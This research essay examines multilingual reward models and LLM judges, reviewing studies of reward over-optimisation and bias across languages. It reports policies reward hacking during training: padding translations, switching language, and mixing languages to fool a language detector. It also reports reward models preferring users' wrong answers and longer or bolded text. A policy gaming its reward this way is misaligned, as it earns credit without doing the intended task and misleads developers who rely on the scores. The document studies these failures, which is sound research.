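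The third row shows the result closest to over-optimisation. Once the language check had ruled out the crudest form of reward hacking, training raised the xCOMET score by 5 points but lowered spBLEU by more than 3. Liu and colleagues attribute this to added material. Without the word check, translations averaged 79 tokens, compared with 65 for the full method and 62 for human translations. Anyone using only xCOMET would have preferred the version without the word check. The two evaluators miss similar errors, which is the danger of shared error that Eisenstein and colleagues found in reward models.

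However, spBLEU is also biased. It penalises wording that differs from the human translation, and the word check pushes outputs towards the length that spBLEU favours. The check's weight also needed tuning, because average spBLEU on a validation set rose from 12.9 to 19.7 as the weight rose from 0 to 20, but dropped to 16.7 at 25.

The gains from the full method varied by language. The table shows translation from many languages into each of seven.

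| Into | spBLEU before | spBLEU after | xCOMET before | xCOMET after |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English | 32.2 | 32.6 | 88.7 | 90.4 |
| Arabic | 17.5 | 17.8 | 57.6 | 68.1 |
| Turkish | 12.2 | 18.0 | 65.1 | 73.4 |
| Hindi | 16.6 | 18.0 | 53.5 | 58.6 |
| Russian | 21.5 | 22.5 | 80.5 | 82.4 |
| Chinese | 18.4 | 20.1 | 70.3 | 72.0 |
| Swahili | 13.2 | 17.2 | 53.7 | 62.2 |

Turkish and Swahili gained most by spBLEU, and English hardly changed. Part of the Swahili gain came from the policy writing in Swahili more often, up from about 83% of the time before training to almost always afterwards. The Arabic result is harder to explain because xCOMET rose by more than 10 points but spBLEU rose by only 0.3. Either the new Arabic translations are better in ways that word overlap doesn't measure, or they score higher with a learned evaluator without being much better.

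Human judges compared the old and new translations for two other language pairs. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred the new translation in 42% of cases and the old one in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. So MetricX was a usable reward once the two checks had blocked its worst errors.

### A training reward that peaked and fell

Zhang and colleagues also report a training run whose reward peaked near step 100 and then fell. They call this reward hacking, but the curve alone does not support the label.

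Reward hacking and over-optimisation both involve a rising reward. If the training reward falls, the policy is getting worse at what it is trained to maximise. The likely cause is a problem with the optimisation, such as updates that are too large or a KL penalty that outweighs the reward.

Reward hacking could still produce such a curve if the total reward has several parts. The training method that Zhang and colleagues propose rewards both correct verdicts and well-structured evaluation criteria. A policy might learn to earn one of these rewards easily and neglect the other, and the curve for the neglected reward would then fall. Showing that this happened would require the curves for all the parts, the total that the algorithm maximised, and an independent measure of quality. Without these, the run is evidence of unstable training and has little bearing on whether a language mismatch makes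 a reward easier to hack.

### Passing a language detector

The language check in the translation work is itself a reward, so a policy can learn to satisfy it too. Wang, Liu and colleagues encountered this in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (July 2026) while training models to reason about mathematics in French, Portuguese, Japanese, Korean and Thai.

The models had a strong incentive to use English. When Wang and colleagues rewarded a 4-billion-parameter model only for correct answers, on MMATH, a set of difficult problems, it wrote at most about 3% of its reasoning steps in the language of the question. A small bonus of 0.1 for responses that a detector classed as in the right language raised this to between 90% and 97%, but average accuracy fell from 32.9% to 26.8%. A policy that could reason in English and still collect the bonus would avoid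 this loss of accuracy.

The plain bonus mostly worked as intended, but M-Thinker, an earlier method that Wang and colleagues reproduced, led to reward hacking. M-Thinker combines a similar language reward with a reward for reasoning that agrees with an English solution, as judged by a stronger model. The policy learned to write the solution to a Thai question in a mix of Thai, English and Chinese, with enough Thai to pass the language detector. In one case the detector put the probability of Thai above 99.9999%. The final answer was correct, but a Thai reader would have struggled to follow the reasoning.

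A stricter measure shows the difference. Wang and colleagues classified the language of each line and counted a response as successful if the answer was correct and enough lines were in the right language.

| Method | At least 80% of lines | At least 95% of lines |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain language bonus | 31.6 | 27.2 |
| M-Thinker | 38.2 | 22.9 |
| Progressive code-switching | 37.9 | 34.3 |

M-Thinker looks best under the loose standard and worst under the strict one. Progressive code-switching, the new method, rewards the policy for the share of lines in the target language and gradually raises the required share from 10% to 95%. The policy could exploit this by packing its English into a few very long lines. Its longest lines were longer than under the plain bonus, averaging 223 tokens in French compared with 184. But a separate model detected mixed language in at most 1.6% of them, so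 the policy does not seem to have hidden English this way.

This is reward hacking in the strict sense, because the policy received a language reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The flaw was in an off-the-shelf detector that gave one label to a whole response. The detector caused little trouble until the policy could increase another reward by mixing languages. How easily a policy can exploit one reward therefore depends partly on its other rewards.

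### Correct answers without a reward

A reward can be unequal across languages without giving a policy anything to exploit. *Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (Zhou, Jiang and Zhou, August 2026) studied rule-based checks of mathematical answers. It compared a strict verifier, which accepted an answer only if it matched the reference character for character, with a more careful check that recognises different ways of writing the same number. Three models answered 80 problems eight times each in three languages. The table shows how often the strict verifier rejected a correct answer, in per cent.

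| Model | English | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 14.3 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.2 | 64.2 | 7.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 34.2 | 9.0 | 8.4 |

It never accepted a wrong answer. If $a$ is the share of answers that are correct, $f_n$ the share of correct answers rejected and $f_p$ the share of wrong answers accepted, the average reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[r] = a(1-f_n) + (1-a)f_p.$$

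When $f_p = 0$, a policy can raise its reward only by getting more answers right or by writing correct answers in a form the verifier accepts, and neither would count as hacking. MetricX failed in the opposite way, by giving high scores to bad translations.

Rejecting correct answers also distorts evaluation and training. Qwen3-8B was right 75% of the time in Japanese and 95% in English, but its average reward would have been only 0.27 in Japanese against 0.83 in English. A developer who looked only at the reward would conclude that the model was very poor at mathematics in Japanese. Training on such a reward discourages sound reasoning along with the rejected format, and it provides no training signal when every response in a group gets the same score. Zhou and colleagues saw this in a short run with Qwen3-4B, where the reward did not vary within any group.

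The verifier rejected 308 correct Japanese answers from Qwen3-8B, 307 of them because the number was in angle brackets. For the other two models, it was least reliable in English, the language with the most training data, mostly because they wrapped their answers in formatting marks. The language in which the verifier was least reliable therefore depended on how each model formatted its answers. When Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B to give bare numbers, the strict verifier's errors no longer differed between languages, although the model remained less accurate in Japanese.

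The strict verifier's bias appeared only when it scored answers that the models had written themselves. On a fixed set of prepared answers with the same format variations in each language, it was wrong about 71% of the time in all three languages, and the rates differed by less than one percentage point. M-RewardBench also uses prepared responses, so it too could miss differences between languages.

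### The missing comparison

Defenders of cross-lingual transfer can reply that none of these experiments tested it. MetricX scored every language pair with the same multilingual network, so there was no native estimator to compare with a foreign one. The language detector and the exact-match verifier did not learn from preference ratings. To support the weakening view, an experiment would have to train the same policy separately against a native and a foreign reward model, with equal optimisation, and find that the foreign one led to worse responses.

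Wu and colleagues came closest to doing this. Their balanced averages are evidence against a large weakening effect in the six languages they tested, but only near the starting policy. The translation policy collapsed under reinforcement learning, which let it exploit its reward much further than choosing among 64 samples would.

Another reply, that the failures come from crude rewards or from languages with little data, is only partly right. Crudeness explains the failures of the exact-match verifier and the whole-response detector, both of which a developer can easily replace. It explains less about the failures with MetricX, which Liu and colleagues chose because it had agreed best with human ratings in a 2024 evaluation. Scarce data cannot be the whole explanation, because errors also occurred in Spanish and German, which have plenty of data. But Liu and colleagues selected language pairs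 that the starting policy translated poorly, so a stronger policy might have produced fewer wrong-language outputs for training to amplify.

A native reward model might not have prevented the collapse. If it was trained only on ratings of Spanish summaries, its training data included no English summaries marked down for being in English, and it could be as insensitive to language as MetricX. A foreign reward model carries an extra risk only if it favours text in its own language, and whether judges do this is a separate empirical question. An English reward model with that preference would reward a Spanish policy for drifting into English, while a Spanish one would discourage the drift.

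The failures do show that a multilingual reward model's accuracy on ordinary responses is a poor guide to what it will score highly under optimisation. They also affect how to interpret comparisons between native and foreign reward models. If a Spanish policy began to mix English into its summaries, its win rate would fall only if the evaluator penalised the mixture, and an evaluator as insensitive to language as MetricX would not penalise it.

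## Whether reward models rely more on words in their own language

If the protection view is right, a reward model should rely more on particular words when it scores text in the language of the ratings it was trained on. Researchers can check this without training a policy. The quality view does not depend on such a difference. The weakening view, if anything, implies the opposite, because a reward model that understands a language poorly may rely on length, familiar names and other surface features.

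### Predicting rewards from word counts

Wu and colleagues checked the claim with their six summarisation reward models. Each model scored the validation data in all six languages, which gave six native sets of scores and 30 foreign ones. For each set, they fitted a linear regression that predicted the score from word counts alone:

$$\hat r(y) = b_0 + \sum_w b_w\,c_w(y).$$

Here $c_w(y)$ is the number of times that word $w$ occurs in text $y$, and $b_w$ is the number of points that the regression gives for each occurrence. Researchers call this a bag-of-words model because it ignores word order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" get the same prediction. They then calculated

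$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_y \big(r(y) - \hat r(y)\big)^2}{\sum_y \big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2},$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score. $R^2$ is the share of the variation in scores that word counts account for. If it is 1, a list of word values reproduces the reward model's scores exactly.

The average $R^2$ was 0.65 for native use and 0.63 for foreign use. Wu and colleagues conclude from this that reward models are more likely to overfit to words in their own language. The comparison is balanced, since every reward model and every language has the same weight in both averages. But the gap is small and has other possible causes, and Wu and colleagues give no confidence interval for it.

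Even if a reward model gave each word the same value in both languages, and so had just as many word-level shortcuts in the foreign language, slightly noisier scores for foreign text would lower $R^2$. Random variation equal to about 3% of the variance of its scores would be enough to lower it from 0.65 to 0.63.

Word counts also reflect a text's length and topic. The counts of all the words in a text add up to its length, so a reward model that gave 0.02 points per word and ignored everything else would have an $R^2$ of 1 without preferring any particular word. If the summaries of football reports happened to be worse than those of election reports, even a perfect reward model would give lower scores to texts containing "goal".

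A regression with many words and few texts can also fit noise. With 500 word counts and 1,000 texts, random scores would give an $R^2$ of about 0.5 on the texts used for fitting. Wu and colleagues don't mention checking the fit on separate texts. If their regressions had fitted half of the otherwise unexplained variation by chance, the true $R^2$ values would be about 0.30 and 0.26, much lower than the reported values and further apart.

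No policy had optimised these texts against the reward models, so the test could miss the words that matter most. A word that is rare in the validation data adds little to $R^2$ even if its bonus is large, but a policy optimised against the reward model could use it often.

$R^2$ also does not show which words a reward model overrates. An English and a Spanish reward model could both have an $R^2$ of 0.64 on Spanish summaries whether they give every word the same value or one rewards *además* and the other penalises it. A mismatch could protect the reward only in the second case. Comparing the values of $b_w$ from the two regressions would distinguish these cases, but Wu and colleagues report only $R^2$. Their result is in the direction the protection view predicts, but it is only weak evidence against the other two views.

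### Scores for single words

*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* offers more direct evidence of word-level bias, although its analysis focuses on English. The researchers asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, then had ten reward models score every token (a word or word fragment) in their vocabularies as an answer. Reward models built on Llama 3 had vocabularies of about 128,000 tokens, and those built on Gemma had about 256,000.

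The results varied widely, even between reward models from the same developer. One developer's model built on Gemma 2 scored "LOVE" highest and also gave a high score to "sonder", a word coined in 2012, while its model built on Llama 3.2 scored "freedom" highest. Across all ten reward models, the base model helped to explain which ones had similar rankings, even after the researchers allowed for each model's position on a benchmark.

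The preference for frequent English words is less certain than the raw counts suggest. Positive words tend to be common, so a reward model that rightly prefers positive answers to a question about the "best" thing will also seem to prefer common words. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis, controlling for each word's emotional tone.

| Prompt asks for | Models favouring frequent words | After controlling for tone |
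|---|---:|---:|
| the best thing | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| the greatest thing | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| the worst thing | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

The evidence for this bias is strongest for "worst", where common words have no advantage from being positive. If the bias comes from pretraining, as the paper suggests, it fits the protection view poorly. Pretraining on Spanish text could make a reward model prefer common Spanish words whether its ratings were in Spanish or English. A Spanish policy already writes those words often, so it could exploit the preference under either reward model, and the KL penalty would do little to stop it.

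Other word-level biases are more likely to come from the ratings. The researchers compared the models' rankings of more than 7,000 people, things and concepts with rankings from a website where volunteers choose between two items at a time. The volunteers placed "Black people" around 200th, but its average rank among the reward models was 6,591st. The volunteers may not be typical of the public, but the gap is very large. The paper attributes the low rank to training data meant to make models harmless, which often mention such groups in responses that raters rejected. This is also a lexical shortcut, but it carries a penalty instead of a bonus, so a policy could raise its reward by avoiding the subject.

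The vocabularies also contain words in many other languages, but the paper does not report a comparison of scores for translation pairs such as "love" and *amor*. Comparing thousands of these pairs would show how closely a word's score follows its meaning.

When the researchers searched for high-scoring answers of several tokens, they found a different kind of shortcut, asterisks, which a policy can use in any language. The Gemma-based reward model gave "LOVE" a score of 4.6, but 9.0 when the word stood between pairs of asterisks, which mark bold type in the formatting notation Markdown. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the version with asterisks should win 99% of comparisons with the plain one.

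### Biases in more recent reward models

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four of which were then at or near the top of the RewardBench 2 benchmark. Most of the biases it examined do not depend on a particular word.

The test for length bias used school mathematics problems, each with a correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a longer version of the correct answer. The correct answers averaged 171 words in the short version and 477 in the long one. A reward model without a length bias should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is short or long. The oldest reward model did no better than chance when the correct answer was short, but usually chose it when it was long. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a short wrong answer to a long correct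 one. Their developers had tried to remove the preference for length and had apparently overcorrected. A policy trained against such a reward model might therefore learn to leave out useful reasoning.

In the test closest to a word-level one, the researchers added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" to the start of some answers. When a correct answer was hedged this way, the reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also consistently preferred a confident wrong answer to a hedged wrong one.

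To reduce these biases, Fein and colleagues looked for a direction in the network's final internal representation, $h$, that separates hedged answers from direct ones. They averaged $h$ over each group, subtracted one average from the other and scaled the result to length 1, which gives a vector $p$. They then removed that component from every response:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^{\top}h)\,p.$$

If the output layer computes the reward as $w^{\top}h$, this changes the score by $-(p^{\top}h)(w^{\top}p)$. The first factor measures how strongly the response contains the feature, and the second measures how much the reward depends on it.

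Removing the direction reduced the penalty for hedging in all five models and also had an effect on the very different prompts in RewardBench 2. Where the original and corrected reward models disagreed, GPT-5.1 judged that the corrected ones favoured responses expressing more uncertainty. The direction seems to represent uncertainty in general as well as the phrase used to find it. If so, an English reward model might also penalise the Spanish phrase *no estoy del todo seguro* ("I'm not entirely sure"), although Fein and colleagues did not test other languages.

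Agreement with the user was harder to remove. The researchers used questions that a reward model could answer correctly, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models preferred the user's wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. No single direction could reduce this without also reducing agreement with users who were right.

They also found that rewards depend slightly on which language model a response resembles. For each of ten language models, they measured how probable a response was under that model compared with the others. The correlation between this relative probability and the reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some pairs of reward model and language model. This could matter for Wu and colleagues' summaries, because the native reward model appears to have started from the same fine-tuned model as the policy. It might have given higher rewards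 to that model's style for reasons unrelated to the words in the ratings.

A bias in a reward model can do little harm under best-of-$n$. With 64 answers per mathematics problem, removing the length direction raised the average accuracy of the selected answers from 62.1% to 62.8%. Wu and colleagues also used 64 samples, so there may have been little reward hacking for a language mismatch to prevent, though summaries leave more room for padding than mathematics answers do.

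### Ratings in 13 other languages

An NVIDIA study seems at first to support the protection view. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected about 40,000 human comparisons. Starting from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, they trained one reward model on the English comparisons, which covered general requests, science and programming, and another on about 8,000 of the comparisons in 13 other languages, most often Chinese.

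The English and multilingual reward models were both tested on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad responses separately. RM-Bench appears to be entirely in English, so here the multilingual model is the foreign one. On the hard part, where the worse response is longer or has more formatting, the multilingual model chose the better response 80.0% of the time and the English model 71.1%. On the easy part, where style favours the better response, the multilingual model chose it 86.5% of the time and the English model 92.1%. The next table shows how often each model preferred the better response under different combinations of style.

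| Better response | Worse response | English reward model | Multilingual reward model |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| short | short | 84.6 | 84.7 |
| short | long | 59.8 | 78.3 |
| short | long, with Markdown | 54.9 | 76.7 |
| long | long | 83.3 | 83.8 |
| long | long, with Markdown | 75.8 | 79.8 |

When the responses have the same style, the two reward models are almost equally accurate. Making the worse response longer lowers the English model's accuracy by 24.8 points and the multilingual model's by 6.4. Markdown has a smaller effect on both.

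This is a clear difference in dependence on style, but language is not the only difference between the datasets. Preferred responses were 3.6% longer than rejected ones in the multilingual data, compared with 8.7% for general requests in English, 10.6% for science and 19.4% for programming. The English data was therefore more likely to teach the reward model to associate length with quality. The two datasets also used annotators from different companies. Length is as easy to measure in Korean as in English, so there is no obvious reason why a change of language alone would remove the dependence.

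Programming data do not account for the whole gap. A reward model trained only on general requests scored 67.5% on the hard part, one trained only on science scored 70.1%, and one trained only on programming scored 52.2%. A model trained on HelpSteer2-Preference, an earlier English dataset, scored 64.5%, although that dataset resembles the multilingual data in its size, prompt source and many slight preferences. Those three features alone are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The smaller length gap and the different annotators remain the most plausible causes.

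Wang and colleagues then trained a policy against each reward model by reinforcement learning. The table describes the responses to Arena Hard, a set of 500 difficult and mostly English prompts.

| Policy | Characters | Headings | Bold markers | List items | Arena Hard score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Before training | 3,020 | 0.6 | 5.5 | 10.2 | 62.4 |
| English reward model | 10,203 | 9.0 | 20.1 | 23.7 | 87.0 |
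| Multilingual reward model | 2,946 | 1.3 | 4.8 | 8.4 | 69.8 |

Preferred responses in the English data were at most a fifth longer than rejected ones, yet the policy learned to write answers more than three times as long as before. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the reward model giving longer answers higher rewards. The answers may not have become worse, because the policy also scored much higher on Arena Hard, which a language model judged. That model may have scored long answers too highly, or the extra detail may have been helpful to users, as Wang and colleagues suggest it would be to beginners.

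The English training run also took more steps than the multilingual one (430 versus 90), but smaller ones, and each run used prompts from its own reward model's data. With steps as large as the multilingual run's, the policy trained against the English reward model collapsed around step 140. The final policies therefore do not show how far each reward model could be optimised against at the same KL divergence.

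### Shortcuts that cross languages

The use of headings in these results is weak evidence that a preference can cross languages. In the multilingual ratings, preferred responses had about 3.6 times as many headings as rejected ones, and training against that reward model roughly doubled the number of headings in the policy's answers, which were mostly in English. But preferred responses also had nearly twice as many bold markers as rejected ones, and training did not increase the policy's use of them.

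For the protection view, the important distinction is between shortcuts that need particular words and those that do not.

| Shortcut | What the policy has to write | Is it available in another language? |
|---|---|---|
| Length | more text | yes |
| Formatting | headings, lists, asterisks | yes |
| Digits and names | the same or similar characters | usually, if the languages share a script |
| Confidence or agreement | the same meaning in other words | probably, if the network represents the meaning alike |
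| A particular word | that word or its translation | only if the preference extends to the translation |

Length was probably important in Wu and colleagues' dialogue experiments, where the reward models agreed with the length rule on 72.6% of items instead of the expected 56.6%. If the rule and the reward models were equally accurate, and $q$ is their accuracy, then

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.566,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.68$. The observed agreement then implies that both were wrong on about 18% of items, compared with 10% if their errors were independent. More than half of the reward models' errors would coincide with errors of the length rule. Some of these may be doubtful ratings, and Wu and colleagues do not give separate figures for native and foreign use.

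Some word preferences can also transfer between languages through shared spelling. "Hospital" is the same word in English and Spanish, and many names do not change between languages that use the Latin alphabet. Russian is the only one of the six summarisation languages with a different script, and Wu and colleagues tentatively suggest that this may be why its reward model transferred poorly. If so, policies in other languages should also be least able to exploit the Russian reward model's shortcuts, and the Russian policy should lose most from using its own reward model. The best-of-64 win rates judged by PaLM-2-L show no such loss. The expected win rate, based on the overall averages for the Russian reward model and the Russian policy, is 63.2%, and the actual rate was 63.6%. This is only one pairing, so noise could still hide a loss of one or two percentage points.

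The case that the protection view needs is a preference for a word with a different spelling in each language. Suppose that adding "moreover" to an English text changes the network's final representation by $\Delta_{\text{en}}$, and adding *además* to the Spanish version changes it by $\Delta_{\text{es}}$. With a linear output layer, the share of the English bonus that carries over is

$$\kappa = \frac{w^{\top}\Delta_{\text{es}}}{w^{\top}\Delta_{\text{en}}}.$$

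If the network represents both words by their shared meaning, $\kappa$ is close to 1 and the language mismatch gives no protection. If the reward depends on features specific to English, $\kappa$ may be close to 0.

Indirect evidence suggests that networks share many representations across languages. Transfer depends on this sharing, and the translation evaluator MetricX gave high scores to Portuguese sentences that should have been in Spanish. But these results concern whole texts. A network could represent the content of two summaries alike and still treat their connecting words differently, especially words such as "moreover" that add little content. A preference for a word with a clear meaning, such as "freedom", would be more likely to carry over to its Spanish equivalent. The language mismatch should therefore protect best against preferences for words that carry little meaning.

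## Whether judges are equally reliable in every language

Most of the win rates cited so far come from language models acting as judges. Such a judge reveals over-optimisation only if it does not share the reward model's errors. It may also be less reliable in Turkish than in English, or favour a certain kind of text more in one language than in another. Four studies from 2026 measured such biases, some of which distort comparisons between reward models while others cancel out.

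### The same responses in 23 languages

Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight evaluators the same RewardBench and M-RewardBench responses in 23 languages. Four language model judges rated each response from 1 to 5, and four reward models scored it as they normally do. The judges' average ratings ranged from 3.20 in Italian to 3.71 in Hindi. The reward models scored English lowest, at −0.54 on a standardised scale, and Greek highest, at 0.54. They tended to give higher scores to responses in languages with less text on the web (a rank correlation of −0.81).

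A benchmark that only tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher can miss such shifts. On safety questions, Skywork-LLaMA did so 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. But with one cut-off score for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English responses and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One bad reply to the question "Why does free speech lead to hate speech?" scored −4.51 in English and 3.57 in Ukrainian.

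Zhou, Resck and colleagues interpret the pattern as leniency towards languages with less data, but they measured the shifts only on responses that raters had rejected. An evaluator that has trouble recognising bad answers in Hebrew will also score them too high, even if it doesn't favour Hebrew in general. The reward model URM-LLaMA shows signs of this. It gave rejected chat answers an average of 1.56 in Hebrew and 0.71 in English, and it picked the better of two chat answers 56% of the time in Hebrew and 97% in English. Poor recognition can't be the whole explanation, because rejected answers in Greek scored as high as those in Hebrew, even though the model's accuracy in Greek was 85%. Scoring the preferred responses too would help to separate the two causes, because a bonus for the language would raise their scores and poor recognition would lower them.

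Subtracting each language's average score reduced the gap between the highest and lowest acceptance rates from 33.4 to 11.6 percentage points, averaged over models and tasks. Much, but not all, of the shift therefore behaves like a constant bonus for each language. The particular combination of response and language accounted for 18.8% of the remaining variation.

### English answers and translated text

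A judge may also have to compare responses in different languages, for example when a Spanish-language policy starts to drift into English. *Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven judges on 11,478 multiple-choice questions in 15 languages. Each judge chose between a correct and an incorrect answer, one in English and the other in another language, and was told to ignore the language. The paper measured bias as the judge's accuracy when the English answer was correct minus its accuracy when the other answer was correct. A judge with accuracies of 85% and 65%, for instance, has an English preference of 20 points.

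When the question was in English, most judges preferred English answers. When it was in the other language, the judges differed. Aya-Expanse-32B still almost always preferred English, but M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to judge in many languages, almost always preferred the language of the question. Drifting into English could therefore raise a Spanish policy's win rate under one judge and lower it under another.

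Familiarity explains only part of this preference. The correlation between how surprising an answer was to the judge and the judge's choice was about −0.3 to −0.4, which accounts for 9% to 16% of the variation. Adding the languages of the answers improved predictions of the judge's choice, most of all for Yoruba.

The bias that Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Translationese Bias in Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge via Disentangled Information Bottleneck*, investigated can arise even when both responses are in the target language. "Translationese" is the slightly unnatural style of translated text. They took 200 items in each of 30 languages and asked GPT-4o to choose between a human-written text and a version that had been through machine translation into another language and back. GPT-4o saw each pair in both orders, and only verdicts that stayed the same counted:

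$$S = \frac{\text{pairs where it chose the machine version both times}}{\text{pairs where it made the same choice both times}}.$$

If GPT-4o made the same choice in both orders for 120 of 200 pairs, and chose the machine version in 72 of them, $S$ would be 0.60. Leaving out the pairs where its choice changed removes the effect of the order, but $S$ may then be based on few pairs in a language where this happens often. Zhang, Chen and colleagues found little bias in languages with plentiful data and much more in languages with scarce data.

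The machine versions that GPT-4o preferred tended to be more predictable to a language model, and their internal representations were closer to those of English text. These correlations do not establish what caused the preference, but they suggest how a judge and an English reward model could make the same mistake. If both score Spanish text higher when it resembles a translation from English, the reward model will select such text and the judge will rate it highly.

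### Equal accuracy in 25 languages

The most reassuring results come from judges of responses about images. In *Lost in Translation*, Laskar, Islam and colleagues (2026) translated two English datasets into 24 languages with Gemini-3-Pro and tested 22 judges on more than 60,000 pairs of responses. On one of the datasets, GPT-5 chose the better response 80.6% to 82.5% of the time, depending on the language, with 80.6% in Kazakh and 81.7% in English. GPT-5-Nano, a smaller version, ranged from 70.5% in Greek to 74.7% in German, and scored 71.2% in English, below its average across languages.

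Laskar and colleagues report that some cheaper models do well in English but become much less accurate in other languages. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, however, also did poorly in English, with an accuracy of 40.2% compared with 40.8% on average. Both figures are below chance, possibly because the researchers' program counted answers it could not read as wrong. A low score in this test can therefore reflect formatting problems as well as poor judgement.

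GPT-5 may also have biases that vary with language, even though its accuracy is similar across languages. A judge that is right 81% of the time in both English and Greek may wrongly favour long answers in one language and translated phrasing in the other. The test could not reveal a preference for translated over natural text, because all the non-English responses were machine translations.

### Which comparisons survive

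Suppose that a judge's score for response $y$ in target language $t$ is

$$J(x,y) = k_t\,q(x,y) + o_t + \lambda_t f(x,y) + \text{noise},$$

where $q$ is true quality and $k_t$ is how strongly the judge responds to it. The constant $o_t$ is a bonus for the language, $f$ is how much the response reads like a translation, and $\lambda_t$ is how much the judge likes that. If reward models A and B each align the same starting policy, the difference between the average scores of the two results is

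$$\bar J_A - \bar J_B = k_t(\bar q_A - \bar q_B) + \lambda_t(\bar f_A - \bar f_B).$$

The bonus $o_t$ no longer appears, so the judge's leniency towards Hindi cannot make an English reward model look better than a Hindi one for a Hindi policy. That leniency would matter if someone compared the average scores of a Hindi policy and an Italian one. Win rates avoid this problem when the judge compares each aligned response with one from the starting policy in the same language, because both responses receive the bonus.

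Differences in $k_t$ affect win rates too. If the aligned response is truly better in a share $p$ of cases and the judge is right with probability $a$, the measured win rate is

$$w = \tfrac12 + (2a-1)\big(p-\tfrac12\big).$$

Suppose alignment improves 70% of responses in both English and Turkish, and the judge is right 90% of the time in English but 70% in Turkish. The measured win rates would be 66% in English and 58% in Turkish, even though the true improvement is the same. Within Turkish, the judge would still rank two reward models correctly on average, but a true gap of five points between them would shrink to two.

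The term in $f$ is more dangerous because it depends on the reward model. For example, an English reward model might choose translation-like text for 60% of Spanish prompts and a Spanish one for 40%. If the judge's preference for such text raises the win rate on those prompts by ten points, it inflates the English reward model's overall win rate by two points relative to the Spanish one's. That is more than the margin of error of about 1.1 points on the difference between native and foreign averages in Wu and colleagues' best-of-64 summaries.

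| Bias in the judge | Two reward models, same target language | Two target languages |
|---|---|---|
| A constant bonus for a language | cancels | distorts average scores, cancels in win rates |
| Weaker recognition of quality | shrinks the gap but keeps the order | distorts both scores and win rates |
| A taste for translated or fluent text | remains if one reward model selects more of it | remains |
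| A preference for English answers | matters if one policy drifts further into English | matters if drift or the preference differs |

The same distinction applies to the search for over-optimisation. A constant bonus raises the whole curve of quality against distance $d$ without moving its peak. A preference for some feature moves the peak if further optimisation produces more of that feature. The invented best-of-$n$ curve from earlier, $d(1 - 0.2d)$, peaks at $d = 2.5$, or about 1,400 samples. If the judge's preference adds $0.2d$, the measured curve peaks at $d = 3$, or about 22,000 samples. Between those two points, the judge's scores would rise while quality fell.

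In Wu and colleagues' dialogue results, the comparison between target languages depends heavily on the evaluator. Averaged over the English and Spanish reward models, people gave the aligned English policy a win rate of 69.5% and the Spanish one 54.2%. Both language model judges reversed the order. PaLM-2-L gave English 61.0% and Spanish 63.7%, and GPT-4 gave them 52.2% and 57.3%. The 15-point gap in the human figures is too large to be due to sampling alone, but different people judged each language, so the discrepancy may come partly from differences between the raters. For best-of-64 summaries, people and both language model judges agreed that the Spanish policy had gained more, though their estimates of the difference ranged from 5.6 to 11.4 points.

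### What PaLM-2-L and GPT-4 have in common

Wu and colleagues' two judges agreed with human raters on 59% to 69% of items, depending on the task and language. People agree with one another about as often, at 63% for English summaries and 67% for Spanish ones in the Seahorse data, and 63% and 66% in two earlier dialogue studies. Wu and colleagues also tested PaLM-2-L on existing human ratings. Its accuracy on pairs of summaries was similar across languages, at 73.0% to 73.7% in five languages and 78.2% in Vietnamese.

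But the two judges agreed with each other more often, on 71% to 75% of items. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the judges are alike and as confirmation that they are reliable. Some extra agreement is expected even between judges that share only their accuracy, because individual people are inconsistent, which lowers every agreement figure that involves them.

One can estimate how much agreement to expect. Suppose that each item has a better response, which people in general would prefer, and that each person and each judge picks it with some fixed probability and errs independently. If $A_{1h}$ and $A_{2h}$ are the two judges' rates of agreement with people, and $A_{hh}$ is the rate between people, the judges should agree with each other at a rate $A_{12}$ given by

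$$2A_{12} - 1 = \frac{(2A_{1h}-1)(2A_{2h}-1)}{2A_{hh}-1}.$$

For English summaries, this is $0.30 \times 0.38 / 0.26 = 0.44$, so the expected agreement is 72%. The table shows the expected and observed figures in per cent.

| Responses | PaLM-2-L and people | GPT-4 and people | Between people | Between judges, expected | Between judges, observed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| English summaries | 65 | 69 | 63 | 72 | 72 |
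| Spanish summaries | 66 | 62 | 67 | 61 | 71 |
| English dialogue | 69 | 59 | 63–66 | 61–63 | 75 |
| Spanish dialogue | 62 | 60 | 63–66 | 58–59 | 73 |

On English summaries, the judges agree exactly as often as independent judges would. They agree ten percentage points more often than that on Spanish summaries, and 12 to 16 points more often on dialogue. For Spanish summaries, this would mean both judges choose the worse response on about 11% of items, compared with 7% if their errors were independent. The excess suggests that something other than the quality people see influences both judges.

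The estimate is rough. The figures for agreement between people come from different items and, for dialogue, from different datasets. People judged only 200 dialogue items in each language, so sampling error could move the expected figures for dialogue by about ten points. Both judges may also detect something real that people overlook, such as a factual mistake in a long answer, in which case the extra agreement would not be error.

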